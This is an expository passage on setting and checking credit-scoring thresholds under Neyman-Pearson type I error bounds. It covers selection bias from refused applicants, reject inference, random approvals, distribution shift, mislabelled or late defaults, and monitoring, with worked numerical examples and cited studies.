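A lender's own records can leave its type I error very uncertain, because refused applicants cannot default. Suppose a lender has been using a threshold of 1. Out of 1,000 applicants, it refused 227 and approved 773, of whom 16 defaulted. It is now considering a threshold of 1.5, which about 7 of the 16 defaulters would still pass.

The true type I error at 1.5 is 6.7%, because 84 of the refused applicants would also have defaulted. The lender cannot learn this from its books. It can only tell that the error lies between 2.8%, if all the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 42%, if none would have. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are at least as risky as the riskiest approved one, the upper limit falls to 17%. Making more loans under the same policy would not narrow this range.

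The umbrella algorithm's guarantee holds only if the held-out defaulters resemble all future applicants who would default. Defaulters from the lender's books had to pass the old threshold, so their scores are unusually high. If the lender uses them to set a 10% bound, its threshold ends up near 2.15 even with plenty of data. The true type I error is then 1.6%, and the lender refuses 56% of repayers. The true error can also exceed the bound if a new model gives high scores to a kind of applicant that the old rule always refused, because the held-out defaulters include no such applicants.

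Cost-weighted rules need the probability of default for each kind of applicant, and selection distorts this less. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) note that models such as logistic regression need no correction if past approvals depended only on the recorded characteristics. But staff may have refused people because of a court judgment that is missing from the data. The approved borrowers are then safer than refused applicants with the same recorded profile, so a model trained on them underestimates the risk for that profile. For profiles that the lender never approved, the model can only extrapolate.

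That last group can be very large. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studied 390,644 applications from 2012 to the online lender LendingClub. LendingClub made no loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, who accounted for 180,903 of the applications. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions, not by type I error. A logistic regression that gave defaults double weight did best on the loans LendingClub had made but worst in an estimate for all applicants. That estimate extrapolates to people with scores below 660, so it doesn't settle which model is better. But a lender that compared the models only on its own loans would not know that the ranking was in doubt.

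### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build or test a model. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers think any benefit is pure chance, while others expect moderate gains. A lender can rarely find out who is right, because it has no true outcomes for the applicants it refused.

Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 1,967 applications that Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which would put its type I error at roughly 12% to 24%. So Monedo may have screened out most would-be defaulters even though 39% of the borrowers it approved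 defaulted.

The next table shows how different ways of handling refused applicants affected a new model. The bad rate is the share of approved loans that would go bad, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Bad rate among approved loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Label them with a cut-off on the model's own predictions | 24.6% |
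| Ignore them, but give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues developed the last method, which first excludes the refused applicants who are most and least like approved ones. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants it is most certain about, marking more as bad than as good, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until performance stops improving. Labelling only a selected few worked better than labelling everyone, because wrong labels did more harm than missing data.

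They gained more by changing how they tested the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Use an existing scorecard to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default.
2. Draw an outcome at random for each of them with that probability, and calculate the performance measure on approved and refused applicants together.
3. Repeat the draws and average the results.

With approved loans alone, the typical error in predicting the bad rate was 3.6 percentage points. With this method, it was 1.3 points. When Kozodoi and colleagues used the predictions to choose an approval rate, the expected return rose by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from better training. (They also report a gain of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, which is 7.8 cents per dollar and exceeds their own maximum.)

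A lender could estimate its type I error in the same way, but the umbrella algorithm's guarantee would not apply to the result, because the drawn outcomes depend on an old scorecard's predictions for people whose real outcomes were never observed.

Some methods are meant to estimate from the data how refused applicants differ from approved ones with the same profile. They require a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a German bank's 9,780 applications, which he and others had analysed in 2013. The bank approved 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The earlier analysis had used months at the current address as the characteristic, but this turned out to be almost useless for predicting repayment.

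None of the 13 recorded characteristics was suitable, nor was any of the six that Bücker tested in 1.8 million LendingClub applications. He proves that this is to be expected when a lender's scorecard makes the best use of the characteristics to predict default, because anything that helps it predict default then also affects approval. In the German data, the 95% range for how much being a good risk multiplied the odds of approval was 1.6 to about 630,000.

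### Lending to some people at random

The most reliable remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the rule would refuse. Suppose the lender with a threshold of 1 approves 5% of them. Out of 10,000 applicants, it makes 113 extra loans, and about 42 default. Each of these borrowers represents 20 applicants the rule would refuse, so the lender estimates that about 840 of those applicants would default. It also approved 159 defaulters in the usual way. They make up 15.9% of the estimated total, so the estimated type I error is 15.9%, with a 95% range of roughly 13% to 20%.

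If a default costs five times the profit on a good loan, the extra loans reduce the lender's total profit by about 2%. The loss is larger where most refused applicants would default. Kozodoi and colleagues assume a typical loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with half recovered after a default. On those terms, a random sample with a 66% bad rate loses about $80 per loan, or $158,000 for 1,967 loans, not counting any harm to the borrowers who default.

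The umbrella algorithm's guarantee is restored only if every would-be defaulter has the same chance of entering the held-out sample. The lender can hold out the 42 defaulters it approved at random and a random 5% of the other 159, about 50 in total, and train on the rest. For a 10% bound with a 5% violation rate, it needs at least 29 held-out defaulters, which takes about 5,800 applicants. Holding out 100 defaulters takes 20,000 applicants.

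*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested such a policy on three real datasets. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how badly selection had distorted the model, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest without random approvals, even though they improved the quality of the lender's rejections. Detecting a distortion takes less data than guaranteeing a bound, so a lender that wants the guarantee may need to approve more people or wait longer.

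Choosing whom to sample can reduce uncertainty more than sampling at random. Mansouri hid the outcomes of some LendingClub loans and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing the outcomes that mattered most for the performance measure removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about it, while revealing a random selection removed 16%. Among applicants it would otherwise refuse, a lender could likewise approve some kinds more often than others, provided it records each person's chance of approval and corrects for it.

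### When the applicants change

At the start of this section, only the mix of defaulters and repayers changed. Two other changes affect the scores within each class:

- Safer people apply, but the risk at each score stays the same. Suppose defaulters' scores now follow N(0.3,1) and repayers' scores follow N(2.3,1), with a base rate of 5.7%.
- The same kinds of people apply, with the same scores, but a recession doubles everyone's odds of default.

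The table shows what happens if the lender leaves its threshold at 1.28, and which threshold a cost ratio of 15.8 would require.

| Change | Base rate | Type I error at 1.28 | Defaulters approved per 1,000 | Threshold for a cost ratio of 15.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10 | 1.28 |
| More would-be defaulters apply | 20% | 10% | 20 | 1.69 |
| Safer people apply | 5.7% | 16% | 9 | 1.28 |
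| Odds of default double | 14% | 14% | 19 | 1.63 |

When safer people apply, the lender approves fewer defaulters than before but still breaks its 10% bound, because the remaining defaulters have higher scores and a larger share of them pass. A cost-minimising lender has no reason to change its threshold, because the model still predicts each applicant's risk correctly. If each applicant's odds of default double, both methods need a new threshold.

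A lender's own decisions can change the applicants too. In the lending model from *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. The risk at each score stays the same, as in the third row, but the scores within each class may shift with every round of lending.

The umbrella algorithm's safety margin covers chance variation in the sample, not changes of this kind. More data from before the recession shrinks the margin and makes a violation more likely. With 100 held-out defaulters, the algorithm's typical threshold gives a type I error of 6.5% after the odds double, which still meets the lender's 10% bound. With 10,000, the margin is much smaller and the error is 13%.

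Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, combine a large old dataset with a small new one when both classes may have changed. A classifier that meets the bound on old data need not meet it on new data, and nobody knows in advance which bound on the old data would be strict enough. (For the doubled odds in the table, it is about 7.3%.) Their method has two stages:

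1. Find the classifiers that roughly meet the bound on the new data and have nearly the lowest type II error there. Among these, keep the ones with the lowest type I error on the old data, without asking for less than α.
2. Choose a classifier that has a low type II error on both datasets. If there is none, use the new data alone.

If the old data are misleading, the method does about as well as one that ignores them. But it needs labelled new cases from both classes, so in a recession the lender has to wait for new borrowers to default. Its guarantee is also looser than the umbrella algorithm's, because the type I error may exceed the bound by an amount that shrinks as the number of new defaulters grows. The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the error.

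### Wrong and late labels

The umbrella algorithm also assumes that every held-out defaulter really defaulted. Suppose a lender's records wrongly list 2% of repayers as defaulters, perhaps because of misdirected payments or identity theft. In the worked example, that adds 18 false defaulters to the 100 real ones, so 15% of the recorded defaulters are repayers. Their high scores raise the threshold. Even with unlimited data, a lender with a 10% bound would set the threshold at 1.96 instead of 1.28 and refuse 48% of repayers instead of 24%.

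The same records distort a cost-weighted rule less. With a cost ratio of 15.8, the lender approves anyone whose recorded risk is below 6%, which now corresponds to a true risk of 4%. The threshold rises to 1.49, and the lender refuses 30% of repayers. The bound is distorted more because it depends on the few recorded defaulters with the highest scores, and the mislabelled repayers are in that group.

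Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied this problem with the worked example's two bell curves. With 15% of recorded defaulters mislabelled and a 5% bound, the threshold rises to about 2.52, where the true type I error is only 0.6%. They correct it by estimating how far the recorded error exceeds the true one:

recorded error − true error = [(1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁)] × (G₀ − G₁)

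Here m₀ and m₁ are the shares of recorded defaulters and recorded repayers who really defaulted. G₀ and G₁ are the shares of those two groups who score below the threshold, which the lender can calculate from its faulty records. In this example, a recorded error of 13.8% corresponds to a true error of 5%, so the lender can use a much lower threshold.

The lender has to supply m₀ and m₁ from outside the data, and should understate the mislabelling. If it overstates the mislabelling, it subtracts too much and the type I error may exceed the bound. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that are right on average do not keep the type I error below the bound with high probability, because some of them overstate the mislabelling.

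Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the mislabelling from the faulty data. They show that this requires further assumptions, because different combinations of mislabelling and true class distributions can produce identical records. They therefore assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between classes is a weighted sum of known features. The worked example satisfies this because its likelihood ratio is e^(2s − 2), which has logarithm 2s − 2. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated error rates may be wrong too.

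Both methods also assume that mislabelling does not depend on an applicant's characteristics once the true class is known. Late defaults probably violate this assumption. Suppose half of all defaulters stop paying within the period the data cover and have scores distributed as N(0,1), while the other half stop later and have scores distributed as N(0.5,1). A lender that sees only the early defaulters sets its threshold at 1.28, which 10% of them exceed. But 22% of the late defaulters also exceed it, so the overall type I error is 16%.

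The lender can avoid this by using only loans old enough to have reached the end of their term, although current applicants may differ from those earlier borrowers. It can also define default over a shorter period, such as falling three months behind on payments within the first year. The bound then covers only early defaults, and the lender has to allow for later losses separately.

### Monitoring a bound

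Even a threshold that met its bound at first needs regular checks. The quickest check compares the scores of new applicants with those of past ones and needs no repayment data. It would detect the changes in the second and third rows of the table of changes, but not the one in the last row, where the odds of default double but the scores stay the same. To detect that change, the lender has to wait for repayment data and compare predicted with actual defaults at each score.

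This comparison suits a cost-weighted rule well. With a cost ratio of 15.8, about 6% of borrowers just above the threshold should default, and the lender can see whether more of them do. An overly strict rule is harder to detect, because the evidence would have to come from people just below the threshold, whom the lender refused.

To check a bound, the lender needs new defaulters from the whole range of scores, so it again has to approve some applicants at random. If none of 59 such defaulters scores above the approval threshold, the lender can be 95% confident that its type I error is at most 5%. But a lender whose true error is 2.5% has only a 22% chance of passing this test, so it would usually need a larger sample to show that it complies.

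Detecting a violation is also slow. Suppose the lender has 100 new defaulters and raises an alarm if 16 or more would pass. When the error is exactly 10%, this happens about 4% of the time. If the error has risen to 14%, it still happens less than a third of the time. With 1,000 applicants a month and 5% random approvals, collecting the 100 defaulters takes 20 months of lending. If default means falling 90 days behind within two years, the last results arrive nearly four years after the lender starts.

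Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps that chance below 5% but makes each test less likely to detect a real violation.

The guarantee covers one threshold at a time. If the lender sets a new threshold every year from fresh data, each with a 5% violation rate, there is up to a 23% chance that at least one of five thresholds breaks the bound. A lender that has promised to stay within the bound for all five years needs a violation rate of about 1% per threshold to keep that chance near 5%. For a 10% bound, this raises the minimum number of held-out defaulters from 29 to 44.
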